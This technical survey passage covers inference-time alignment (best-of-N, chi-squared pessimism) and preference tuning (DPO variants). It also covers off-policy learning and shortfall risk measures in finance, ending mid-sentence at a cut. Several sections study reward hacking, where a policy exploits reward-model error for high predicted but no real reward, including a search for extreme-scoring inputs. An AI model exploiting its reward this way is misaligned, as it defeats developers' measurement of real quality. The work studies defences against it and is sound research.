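Best-of-N raises no answer's probability more than N-fold, so its coverage coefficient is at most N and errors can cost it at most ε√N. This cost grows with N, but to compete with a policy of coverage C, best-of-N needs somewhat more than C draws. Huang and colleagues bound the total shortfall, up to constant factors, by

C · log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

for rewards between 0 and 1. The best choice of N leaves a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring the logarithm, whereas the unavoidable loss is about (Cε²)^(1/2). They also prove that best-of-N can't improve on this dependence on ε in general. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate therefore lowers the unavoidable loss by a factor of a thousand, but best-of-N's worst-case shortfall only by a factor of a hundred.

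N controls both how hard the method searches and how far it strays from the base model, but a developer with more computing power would like to search harder without straying further.

Inference-time pessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, gives each job its own parameter. It aims for the distribution that maximises predicted reward minus a χ² penalty with weight β. This has the shape already familiar from the L^2 norm penalty, with a density ratio of

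h(y) = (r̂(y) − b)_+ / β,

where b is the threshold. The algorithm draws N answers and finds the b for which these ratios average 1 over the sample. It then goes through a batch of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its ratio, which is known as rejection sampling. It returns the first one it accepts. In the example, with the β that matches ε = 0.09, it always accepts E, accepts D 56% of the time and C 34% of the time, and never accepts A or B. It looks at about twelve answers on average before it accepts one.

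Setting β to about ε/√C keeps the shortfall to at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the unavoidable loss. Drawing more answers only brings the algorithm closer to its target distribution, so the guarantee doesn't get worse. But the developer has to choose β without knowing C, and perhaps without knowing ε.

Rejection sampling also needs far fewer draws with the χ² penalty than with KL, because the number of draws is roughly the largest density ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, that ratio is at most 21 under the χ² penalty, but it can approach e^20, or nearly half a billion, under a KL penalty with the same weight.

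Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU) and harder mathematics (MATH). They used small base models and four reward models, and gave each method up to 8,192 answers per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, for the base model Mistral-7B with the smallest and the largest reward model:

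| Task | Smallest: best-of-N | Smallest: pessimism | Largest: best-of-N | Largest: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| MMLU | −1.7% | +1.3% | +22.2% | +24.6% |
| MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Pessimism prevents the losses with the poor reward model but gives up some of the gains with the good one on both GSM8K and MATH. The MMLU differences are well within the margin of error. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because β was tuned for each case while N was fixed at 8,192. When N was tuned too, the two methods performed about equally.

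This tie makes sense because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, so the ideal policy is the base model restricted to right answers. Its density ratio to the base model is the same for every right answer, so the largest ratio equals the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues prove that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in this situation. The experiments therefore could not show the advantage that the theory predicts for graded rewards.

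### Changing one line of preference tuning

Choosing among thousands of answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train the model to give the answers people prefer. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r*(a) − r*(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method, skips the separate reward model. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy satisfies r(a) = β · log h(a) + constant, so a policy implicitly defines a reward. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to make the observed choices likely. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

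−log σ(β · log h(a) − β · log h(b)).

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) replace log h with h + log h and clip the difference inside σ to a fixed range. They call the result χ²-Preference Optimization. The new term comes from the same marginal condition as before, r = β · f′(h) + constant, which the best policy satisfies when the penalty is β times the reference average of f(h). For the χ² penalty, f(h) is ½(h − 1)², whose derivative, h − 1, supplies the h. The KL penalty supplies the logarithm. The χ² penalty alone wouldn't work here, because it can set an answer's probability to zero, and the formula linking reward to policy then fails. The logarithm keeps every probability positive. For highly rated answers the h dominates, so the density ratio grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

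Comparisons can only measure differences in reward, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't affect people's choices. The analysis therefore uses the squared error in the predicted difference in reward between two base-model answers. If the root mean square of this error is ε, a policy's true improvement over the base model is at least its predicted improvement minus ε√(χ²/2). This is the penalty for errors that average zero, and it is zero when the policy is the base model.

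The guarantee is that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy falls short of any policy π* by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient of π* alone. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy the model could represent. The guarantee assumes that Bradley–Terry holds, that the network can represent the best regularised policy, and that its implicit rewards are bounded. The constant contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, and this factor is about 22,000 for R = 5. The guarantee therefore describes how the data requirement grows with C, but it is of little use for computing how many comparisons to collect.

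The Bradley–Terry assumption rules out cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that if such preferences are allowed, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the best policy.

They illustrate the difference from KL with four answers and n comparisons. The base model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and otherwise gives a fourth answer worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrongly which is the good one. With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL policy gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time, while the policy with the mixed penalty gives it 3% of the time. A stronger KL penalty helps, but even at the best weight the policy's expected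 value is 0.08 below that of the safe answer, compared with 0.03 below for the mixed penalty at β = 0.1. A more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix shows that DPO fails for every value of β.

In an experiment on summarising online posts, Huang and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters by both methods. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χ² tuning | DPO |
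|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. The other rows show that χ² tuning tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training far better than DPO does. Part of this is expected, because the extra term in the loss makes the penalty stronger at the same β. In practice, a developer can be less precise in choosing the settings, but the experiment tested one small model on one task.

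### When KL fails completely

KL can fail more severely if rewards have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a predicted reward that is heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then have both an arbitrarily high average predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

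The construction gives rewards above some high level t a probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. With c = 5 and the same 1/t³ tail as in the earlier example of a KL penalty failing, the numbers are:

| Level t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence | L^2 norm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 5,000 |

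As t rises, the policy almost always behaves like the base model and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while the L^2 norm grows. But if the error's tail is so heavy that its mean square is infinite, ε is also infinite and the L^2 bound guarantees nothing.

If the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change its average. The heavy tail in the predicted reward must then come from the error, and the policy earns an enormous predicted reward while being no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the error and the true reward are instead independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. Their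 theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training might not find them.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They then searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so this attack on these models yields little reward for a large divergence. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, since the error is only one part of the score. They add that later reward sources may have heavier tails.

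### Reward or win rate?

The case for χ² penalties depends on measuring reward errors by their mean square. Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute this choice in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, so doubling every predicted reward doesn't change which answer it picks, but can greatly change the squared error. It is also unclear what a true numerical reward would be when people only compare answers.

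They therefore judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. The reward model's error, ε_pw, is how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random base-model answers, with an adjustment for ties. If a policy makes no answer more than M times as likely as the base model does, its true win rate is within M · ε_pw of the win rate the reward model predicts. This is Hölder's inequality with p = 1 and q = ∞, the same bound that underlies quantilizers. Best-of-5 sampling has M = 5, so if the two rankings disagree on 2% of pairs, the predicted win rate is at most 10 percentage points too high.

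By this standard, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N still does harm, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N answers and chooses at random among the top N/M. As N grows, the variant approaches a quantilizer with fraction k = 1/M. Its guarantee improves with N because the limit on the density ratio depends only on M. In the five-answer example, sampling from the top fifth gives a true reward of 0.69, better than every method in the table.

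They also construct a case in which linear reweighting does worse than the quantilizer. With convenient numbers, the base model gives answer B 80% of the time, C 19% and P 1%. The predicted rewards are 0, 0.25 and 1, and the true ones are 0.5, 1 and 0. The ideal policy always gives C and wins 90.5% of comparisons with the base model. The quantilizer that samples from the top fifth wins 86.0%. Linear reweighting wins at most 74.8% for any β, because P's high predicted reward gives it four times C's weight per unit of base probability. Other numbers can make the ratio of linear reweighting's loss to the quantilizer's as large as one likes.

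In this case the reward model has a root mean squared error of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the L^2 guarantee is almost vacuous. But the objection still holds when the error is smaller. If the true rewards are 0.01 for B, 0.26 for C and 0 for P, the ranking is unchanged and the error falls to 0.10, but the top fifth still does better in both expected reward and win rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem about inference-time pessimism, which concerns the worst error in the L^2 ball. The error with these rewards is a narrow spike, which is the kind that favours even sampling.

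Win rates also have a serious weakness, because they count a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally, as one loss. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ranking error doesn't bound the loss in expected reward. Their criterion is better suited to choosing between two drafts of a letter than to a setting where a rare answer could do great harm.

### Adapting the caution to the prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution varies from prompt to prompt. They use a family of weights with a parameter α between 1 and 2,

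w(y) = (1 + (α − 1) · r̂(y)/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

which approaches the exponential weights of a KL penalty as α falls to 1 and is linear at α = 2. For λ = 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5 when α is near 1, about 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

For each prompt, the method uses the top scores to estimate how densely scores cluster near the maximum. α moves towards 2 if many are close to it and towards 1 if high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the first case "heavy-tailed", but *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses the term differently. The scores in Hsu and colleagues' work are all between 0 and 1, so none can be extreme in that paper's sense.

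The experiments covered GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. They also included open-ended requests, with another reward model used as the true reward. The performance of best-of-N eventually declined as N grew, while that of pessimism levelled off early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher true reward than pessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N.

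The comparison may understate what pessimism can do, because Hsu and colleagues' formula for it makes the weights proportional to the score and omits the threshold. In the five-answer example, such weights give a true reward of 0.49, compared with 0.655 when the threshold excludes A and B. Their own family has no positive threshold either, so even its most cautious member keeps sampling mediocre answers.

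The argument for adapting α compares upper bounds on each method's shortfall, but a method with a better bound may not perform better. It also treats the size of the reward error as fixed, so α depends only on how the scores are spread. The method would therefore choose the same α for two prompts with identical score distributions, even if the reward model were reliable on one and badly wrong on the other. Hsu and colleagues also note that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

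## Choosing a policy from logged data

The norm penalty also arises when every reward is correct and there is no opponent. Suppose a website logs the advertisements it shows and the clicks they get. The log doesn't show whether a visitor would have clicked on a different advertisement, and it has little data on advertisements the site rarely showed. Off-policy learning is the search for a better policy using such data.

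The reference distribution ν is now the old policy, which produced the log, and the candidate μ is a new policy. Importance weighting estimates the new policy's value by multiplying each logged reward f(x_i) by the density ratio of the option that earned it:

(1/N) · Σ h(x_i) f(x_i).

If the new policy chooses an option three times as often as the old one, that option's logged rewards count three times. The ν-average of h·f equals the μ-average of f, so the estimate is right on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of choosing every option the new one can choose.

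The estimate from any one log can still be far off. For the trading desk's candidate "always C", the estimate is zero if the traders never used C during the logged days, and three times C's average profit if they used C three times in a hundred days.

### Sampling error as a radius

Suppose that no reward is larger than R in absolute value. The N terms are independent, so the variance of their average is the variance of one term divided by N. The variance of one term is at most E_ν[h²f²], which is at most R²·E_ν[h²]. Therefore

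variance of the estimate ≤ R²‖h‖_2² / N.

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, turned this into a lower bound on the new policy's value. They used Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's. If an estimate has variance σ² and is right on average, the probability that it is too high by t or more is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting this probability to δ gives t = σ√((1 − δ)/δ). With the variance bound in place of σ², it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

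E_μ[f] ≥ (1/N) · Σ h(x_i) f(x_i) − R√((1 − δ)/δ) · ‖h‖_2/√N.

This is the norm penalty for p = q = 2, with radius ε = R√((1 − δ)/(δN)). The radius halves when the log is four times as long. Metelli and colleagues write the penalty in terms of the "exponentiated 2-Rényi divergence", d₂. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log E_ν[h²], so its exponential is the squared L^2 norm of h.

Suppose that the trading desk's log contains the three plans in their usual proportions, with average profits of 5, 6 and 9, and that no day's profit or loss exceeds 10. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the lower bounds are:

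| Candidate | 1,000 days (ε = 1.38) | 10,000 days (ε = 0.44) | 100,000 days (ε = 0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 3.91 | 4.85 | 5.15 |
| The mixed candidate | 3.68 | 5.28 | 5.79 |
| Always B | 3.24 | 5.13 | 5.72 |
| Always C | −4.78 | 4.64 | 7.62 |

With 1,000 days of data, carrying on as before is the best of the four options. With 100,000 days, the desk has seen plan C about a thousand times and can safely switch to it.

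The 95% confidence level applies to a candidate that the desk picked before looking at the log. A search through many candidates is subject to the optimizer's curse. To cover 1,000 candidates at once, the desk can divide δ by 1,000, but this raises the factor √((1 − δ)/δ) from 4.4 to 141. A sequel, *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020), gives another bound that cuts off every weight above a threshold. Its corresponding factor rises only from 5.3 to 9.6 for the same change in δ. The sequel doesn't use this bound for learning because the cut-off creates kinks in the objective that hinder gradient methods.

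There is a simple reason why the L^2 norm appears here. The traders use plan x on about Nν(x) days, so the plan's average profit has a variance of about σ²/(Nν(x)), where σ² is now the variance of one day's profit. A candidate combines these averages with weights μ(x), and their errors are independent, so the variance of the combination is

Σ μ(x)² · σ²/(Nν(x)) = σ²‖h‖_2²/N.

The same calculation gives a radius for the opponent's ball that covers sampling error. With K plans, the squared L^2 norm of all the errors together averages about Kσ²/N. For three plans and 10,000 days, by Markov's inequality, the true averages are within 0.77 of the measured ones with 95% probability. A penalty with ε = 0.77 instead of 0.44 is therefore safe for every candidate, including one the desk picks after studying the log. This radius grows with √K, so it is of little use with a million options.

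*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the standard cautious rule for logged data, which subtracts a confidence width from each option's average reward and chooses the option with the highest result. The width is proportional to 1/√(Nν(x)), so it matches the norm penalty for always choosing x. For a mixture, the norm penalty is smaller than the average of its options' widths, because independent errors partly cancel. Mixing can therefore give an agent a higher guarantee even when there is no opponent.

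### An algorithm built on the bound

"Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling" (Metelli et al., 2018) introduces an algorithm called POIS. It runs the current policy for N episodes, then uses that data to improve the policy in many small steps, each of which raises the lower bound. When it can't raise the bound any further, it collects new episodes with the improved policy, which becomes the new reference. The penalty thus determines how far the policy can change before the algorithm needs new data.

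In the action-based form, each option is a whole episode. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the density ratio, which leaves a product of one factor per step:

h = Π π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

Long episodes are a problem because the per-step ratios are multiplied together. Suppose a robot's actions follow a normal distribution and the new policy shifts the mean by 0.14 standard deviations at every step. The squared norm for one step is only 1.02, but over 500 steps it is 1.02^500, or about 20,000. Dividing N by the squared norm gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of episodes from the new policy that would be equally informative. In this example, 20,000 logged episodes are about as informative as one episode from the new policy.

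The parameter-based form avoids this growth by drawing the policy's parameters from a normal distribution at the start of each episode and then acting without further randomness. Learning adjusts the mean and spread of that distribution. Because both densities are normal, the algorithm can compute the ratio's norm exactly, whatever the episode's length. But the norm grows with the number of parameters. For example, shifting each of a thousand parameters by 0.14 standard deviations gives a squared norm of about 400 million.

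Metelli and colleagues had to approximate the norm in the action-based form, because its exact value depends on how the environment responds to actions, which is unknown. The worst state's squared norm raised to the power of the number of steps is a safe bound, but it is far too conservative. They instead multiply the per-step squared norms along each logged episode and average the products. This can understate the penalty if the new policy leads more often to states where it differs most from the old one.

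For neural networks, the parameter-based form estimates the effective sample size from the samples' importance weights and treats the parameters feeding into each neuron as a separate block. This estimate is always at least 1, however far the new policy has moved, so the penalty is bounded even though the true norm is not.

With these changes, the lower bound is no longer guaranteed to hold, and δ becomes a setting to tune. For the action-based form with neural networks, the best value was 0.99 on all four tasks, which corresponds to a bound with 1% confidence and a penalty 43 times weaker than at 95%. On a simpler pole-balancing task, 0.4 worked best, while 0.2 kept the policy too close to the old one. With δ = 1, which removes the penalty, the optimised estimate exceeded the return any policy could achieve.

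The neural-network results below are average returns over five runs. The other algorithms' scores come from an earlier benchmark:

| Algorithm | Cart-pole | Mountain Car | Double pendulum | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 4,870 | −61.7 | 4,412 | 96.0 |
| POIS, action-based | 4,843 | −63.7 | 4,232 | 88.7 |
| REINFORCE | 4,694 | −67.1 | 4,117 | 92.3 |
| DDPG | 4,634 | −288.4 | 2,863 | 85.8 |
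| CEM | 4,815 | −66.0 | 2,566 | 68.8 |
| POIS, parameter-based | 4,428 | −78.9 | 3,161 | 76.8 |

TRPO, which caps the KL divergence of each update, had the best average on every task, and action-based POIS came close on most. With simpler linear policies, both forms of POIS did better than TRPO and its successor PPO at balancing a pole on a cart, but worse on the single inverted pendulum. POIS gives each episode one weight, so it can't reward good actions in a bad episode.

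The 2020 sequel weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions can't have affected it. It also pools episodes from several earlier policies, so the reference is a mixture of those policies. The pool's effective sample size is at least the sum of the separate batches' effective sample sizes.

### Smoothing the weights

Newer methods still use the second moment of the weights, but most also shrink the largest weights or do without POIS's separate penalty. Their guarantees rest on the following argument. If a penalty w(π) is at least as large as the estimation error for every policy π at once, then the policy with the highest penalised estimate falls short of the best policy, π*, by at most 2w(π*). This bound doesn't depend on the penalties for other policies, so the log only needs to cover the best policy well. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual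 Bandits* (2026) extends this from average rewards to measures of risk.

Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, compares four ways of shrinking weights. For "always C", where the old policy's probability is 0.01 and the raw weight is 100, they work as follows:

| Method | Change | Example setting | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Raises small old probabilities to a minimum | 0.05 | 20 |
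| Exponential smoothing | Raises the old probability to a power | 0.7 | 25 |
| Implicit exploration | Adds a constant to the old probability | 0.05 | 17 |
| Harmonic weights | Replaces h with h/((1 − λ)h + λ) | λ = 0.95 | 17 |

Each method accepts some bias to lower the variance. Aouali's lower bound covers all four methods and, unlike Cantelli's inequality, holds for every policy at once. It contains a bias term and a penalty of D/(Nλ) + λV/2, where V is a second moment of the shrunken weights, D grows with the distance from a policy fixed in advance, and λ is a free constant. At the best λ, the penalty is √(2DV/N), which has the form of the norm penalty. For technical reasons, the version for mixtures of deterministic policies does not reduce V to account for the mixing. With K actions and unshrunken weights, the main part of V is K for the old policy itself, although the true second moment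 is 1.

Aouali tested the methods on image datasets. The policy guesses a label for each image, and the log shows only whether the guess was right. With clipping held fixed, the new objective beat three earlier ones designed for clipping, except when the old policy guessed nearly at random. With the objective held fixed, the four ways of shrinking weights performed similarly, though harmonic weights did somewhat worse. This agrees with the finding in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) that standard ways of shrinking weights work well. Penalising bias, second moment and distance with coefficients set by hand did better than using the bound itself.

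To choose among a finite set of policies, *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) replaces each weighted reward z with log(1 + λz)/λ when rewards are non-negative. With λ = 0.01, a value of 1 hardly changes, while a value of 100 shrinks to 69. When λz is small, the result is about z − λz²/2, so the average already includes something close to the squared L^2 penalty and the method needs no separate one. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to data that arrives in batches.

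A norm penalty is useless when the norm is infinite. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025) assume only that the weighted reward has a finite moment of order 1 + s, for some s between 0 and 1. The shortfall of their method shrinks like N^(−s/(1+s)). Halving it therefore takes four times as much data when s = 1, where the rate is 1/√N, and eight times as much when s = 1/2.

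The norm itself is also still used. Ten search results can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so a density ratio over whole rankings would often be enormous. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) instead uses the ratio between each document's exposure under the old and new policies, and bounds the variance with the squared L^2 norm of that ratio.

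### Learning without weights

Importance weighting doesn't seem competitive for very large sets of actions, with or without a penalty. On datasets with up to a million actions, Aouali found that it consistently did worse than a simpler method, which raises the log-probability of each logged action in proportion to a reward-based weight. The importance-weighted objective has many poor local optima where gradient methods can get stuck, and a more accurate estimate doesn't remove them. The simpler method avoids this problem for common types of policy because its objective is then concave.

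Long answers from language models cause a similar problem, since an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens, and there can be thousands. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a chi-squared penalty between two distributions over texts. The exact penalty multiplies the squared weights of all earlier tokens and becomes unstable, so the paper instead adds up the chi-squared divergences of the individual steps. If this sum goes to zero, so does the exact divergence.

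Large training runs often learn from answers that an older version of the model wrote, because generating answers is slow. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) lists several current ways of coping with such stale data, including tapered weights and limits based on a second moment. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, study methods that drop the weights altogether. These methods maximise the average, over the old model's answers, of

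A · log π − (β/2) · (log h)²,

where A is the answer's advantage, a measure of how much better it is than others to the same prompt. The best policy satisfies

log h + τh = A/β,

where the constant τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With τ = 0 this is the softmax rule of the KL penalty, and with τ = 1 it has the same form as χ²-Preference Optimization. For an answer with A/β = 10, the density ratio is about 22,000 in the first case and 7.9 in the second.

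Adding a constant to every advantage changes τ, so the choice of baseline determines how cautious the method is. Sakhi and colleagues centre the advantages on the group's average and then add β, which makes τ positive. In their experiments, training was less sensitive to β than with OAPL, an existing method, and worked better with older data.

Training usually needs some limit on how far the policy moves, even if it may not need the weights. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) removed the weights from language-model training and found that training stayed stable as long as a working limit remained. With only one update per batch, the usual limit has no effect because it acts on the density ratio, which is still 1 when the update begins. In that setting, training collapsed and the policy moved far from the reference model.

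## Shortfall risk in finance

Banks hold capital to absorb losses, and the norm penalty appears in one rule for how much they need. A function X gives the net worth of a financial position in each possible scenario, and L = −X is its loss. A supervisor decides which positions are acceptable. The risk of a position, ρ(X), is the least amount of capital m that makes X + m acceptable. If this amount is negative, the owner may withdraw money.

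The industry standard is Value at Risk (Föllmer and Weber, 2015, *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*). A position is acceptable under this rule if the probability of a loss is at most some level, such as 5%. Suppose that a loan has a 4% chance of default, and that a default costs the bank 1. At the 5% level, the bank needs no capital for this loan, and would need none even if a default cost 1,000. If the bank instead holds half of each of two such loans, which default independently, the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%. This is above 5%, so the bank needs capital of 0.5, even though it has spread its risk.

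A convex risk measure rules this out. It has three properties:

- A position that is at least as good as another in every scenario needs no more capital.
- Adding an amount of cash to a position lowers the capital it needs by the same amount.
- A mixture of two positions needs no more capital than the weighted average of what the two need separately.

A coherent risk measure scales with the position, so doubling the position doubles the capital it needs. Föllmer and Schied dropped this requirement because a large position can be harder to sell, which makes its risk grow faster than its size.

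### Capital as a worst case over models

Let P be the reference distribution over scenarios, usually estimated from past data, and let Q be any other probability model with a density ratio dQ/dP. Under a mild continuity condition, every convex risk measure that ignores events of probability zero under P has the form

ρ(X) = max over Q of E_Q[L] − α(Q).

The maximum may be a supremum. The penalty α(Q) is the largest expected loss under Q among acceptable positions. One half of the proof is that if capital m makes X acceptable, then E_Q[L] − m is at most α(Q), so m is at least E_Q[L] − α(Q) for every Q.

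The other half is that no more capital than this is needed. The acceptable positions form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates that set from any position outside it. Because less loss is always better, this hyperplane corresponds to a probability model under which the outside position has a higher expected loss than any acceptable one. In Föllmer and Weber's words, the penalty determines which models the supervisor takes "more or less seriously".

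### From a loss function to a norm

Shortfall risk defines acceptability through a loss function ℓ, which is increasing and convex. A position is acceptable if the average of ℓ(L) under P is at most a fixed level x₀. The required capital is therefore the least m with

E_P[ℓ(L − m)] ≤ x₀.

Föllmer and Schied's Theorem 10 gives the penalty for any such ℓ. It uses the convex conjugate ℓ*(z), which is the largest value of zx − ℓ(x) over all x. By this definition, zx ≤ ℓ(x) + ℓ*(z). Write h for dQ/dP, and apply the inequality with x = L and z = λh, for any λ above zero. After dividing by λ and averaging under P, we get

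E_Q[L] ≤ (1/λ) · (x₀ + E_P[ℓ*(λh)])

for every acceptable position. Each λ gives an upper bound on the penalty, and the theorem states that the lowest of these bounds equals it.

Their Example 13 applies this to the loss function x^p/p for positive x and zero otherwise, with p above 1. Its conjugate is z^q/q for positive z, where q is the dual exponent. The bound becomes

x₀/λ + λ^(q−1) · ‖h‖_q^q / q,

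which is lowest when λ^q · ‖h‖_q^q = p·x₀. Substituting this value gives p·x₀/λ, or

α(Q) = (p·x₀)^(1/p) · ‖dQ/dP‖_q.

With ε = (p·x₀)^(1/p), this is the norm penalty. Hölder's inequality also gives it directly, because a position is acceptable here exactly when the L^p norm of the positive part of its loss is at most ε.

The exponential loss function e^x with x₀ = 1 leads to relative entropy instead. The capital is then log E_P[e^L], which is the softmax agent's score with β = 1 and the loss in place of the utility.

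For the power loss, the required capital m solves ‖(L − m)_+‖_p = ε. This is the threshold equation of the agent's problem with L in place of U, so m equals the threshold b. In the uniform example, with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, p = 2 and ε = 0.02 (so x₀ = 0.0002), the required capital is about 0.894, and losses exceed it 10.6% of the time. The worst-case model is the agent's best distribution, which gives weight only to the scenarios where losses exceed the capital.

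Under the same rule, one of the two loans alone needs capital of 0.9, since 0.04 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.0004, which is ε². If a default cost 1,000 instead of 1, the loan would need 999.9. Holding half of each loan requires only 0.5, because a shortfall then occurs only if both default, and 0.0016 × 0.5² is again 0.0004. Splitting the money between the loans therefore lowers the required capital by 0.4, whereas under Value at Risk it raises it by 0.5.

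This risk measure is convex but not coherent. Doubling the position with evenly spread losses raises its required capital from 0.894 to 1.866, slightly more than double, because the tolerance ε stays the same while the losses double.

### Hedging and doubtful references

A bank can also reduce its capital requirement by trading. Föllmer and Schied allow it to hedge within convex limits, such as a maximum number of contracts, and show that the penalty then gains a second term, the largest expected profit under Q from any permitted trade. A model under which hedging would be very profitable receives a larger penalty because the bank faces less risk under it.

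Suppose the bank can insure up to half of the single loan, at a price of 0.06 per unit of cover. In the worst-case model the loan is certain to default, so the expected loss is 1 and the norm penalty is 0.1. Under this model, insuring half the loan earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.47, so the required capital falls from 0.9 to 0.43.

The reference P may be in doubt. After the financial crisis of 2008, a British regulatory review criticised banks' reliance on a single model derived from past data, and international rules added a version of Value at Risk based on periods of stress. Föllmer and Schied's framework allows a family of reference models, and a position is acceptable only if it meets the shortfall limit under each one. The penalty on Q becomes ε times the smallest norm of its density ratio relative to any reference in the family, and the required capital is the highest that any reference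 gives. If the default probability could be 1% or 4%, the single loan needs capital of 0.8 under the first and 0.9 under the second, so the bank must hold 0.9.

### Why a larger radius means less caution

The agent and the supervisor solve the same equation, but the radius has opposite effects on them. The penalty restrains the agent itself, whereas in finance it restrains an imagined pessimist who looks for an alarming model. Raising ε makes the agent more careful, but it keeps the pessimist closer to P and so lowers the capital:

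| Radius ε | Required capital | Chance under P that losses exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.977 | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.894 | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.689 | 31.1% |
| 0.577 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.457 | 100% |

For evenly spread losses and p = 2, the required capital approaches 1, the largest possible loss, as ε approaches zero. An agent, by contrast, is least cautious when its radius is near zero. At a radius of 1, the supervisor lets the owner withdraw 0.457, even though the position can only lose money.

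The ball of radius ε contains errors that an opponent might use against the agent, whereas for the supervisor it contains shortfalls small enough to tolerate. The penalised loss E_Q[L] − ε‖dQ/dP‖_q is the lowest expected loss under Q that can be reached by cancelling losses with a total norm of up to ε. Cancelling the part of L above b uses exactly this allowance, so the bank needs capital only for the remainder, min(L, b).

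Diversifying differs from randomising in a similar way. A bank that diversifies holds a share of every position at once, so its loss in each scenario is an average of the positions' losses, whereas an agent that randomises ends up with one option chosen by chance. Under a convex risk measure, diversifying can reduce the capital a bank needs. If the bank instead tossed a coin to decide which of the two loans to hold in full, it would still have a 4% chance of losing 1 and would still need capital of 0.9.

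### When the losses themselves are uncertain

The norm can also raise the capital requirement. So far the loss in each scenario was known, and only the scenarios' probabilities were in question. Suppose now that the loss may differ from the stated one by an error with an L^p norm of at most r. For a given model Q, Hölder's inequality shows that such errors can raise the expected loss by r‖dQ/dP‖_q. The highest capital that the position could need is therefore

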